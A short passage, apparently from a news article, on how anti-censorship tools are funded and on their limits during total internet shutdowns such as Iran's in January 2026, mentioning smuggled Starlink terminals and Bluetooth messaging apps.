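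Foreign funders, often the American government, usually pay for these tools. In March 2025 the Trump administration tried to end its grant to the Open Technology Fund, a main funder of such tools, and the fund sued. Tools for getting around everyday censorship also fail when a government cuts off the internet entirely, as Iran's did in January 2026. People with smuggled Starlink terminals could still send some videos abroad, though the authorities jammed the signal. Apps that pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth need no network, but they work only for people who installed them before the shutdown.
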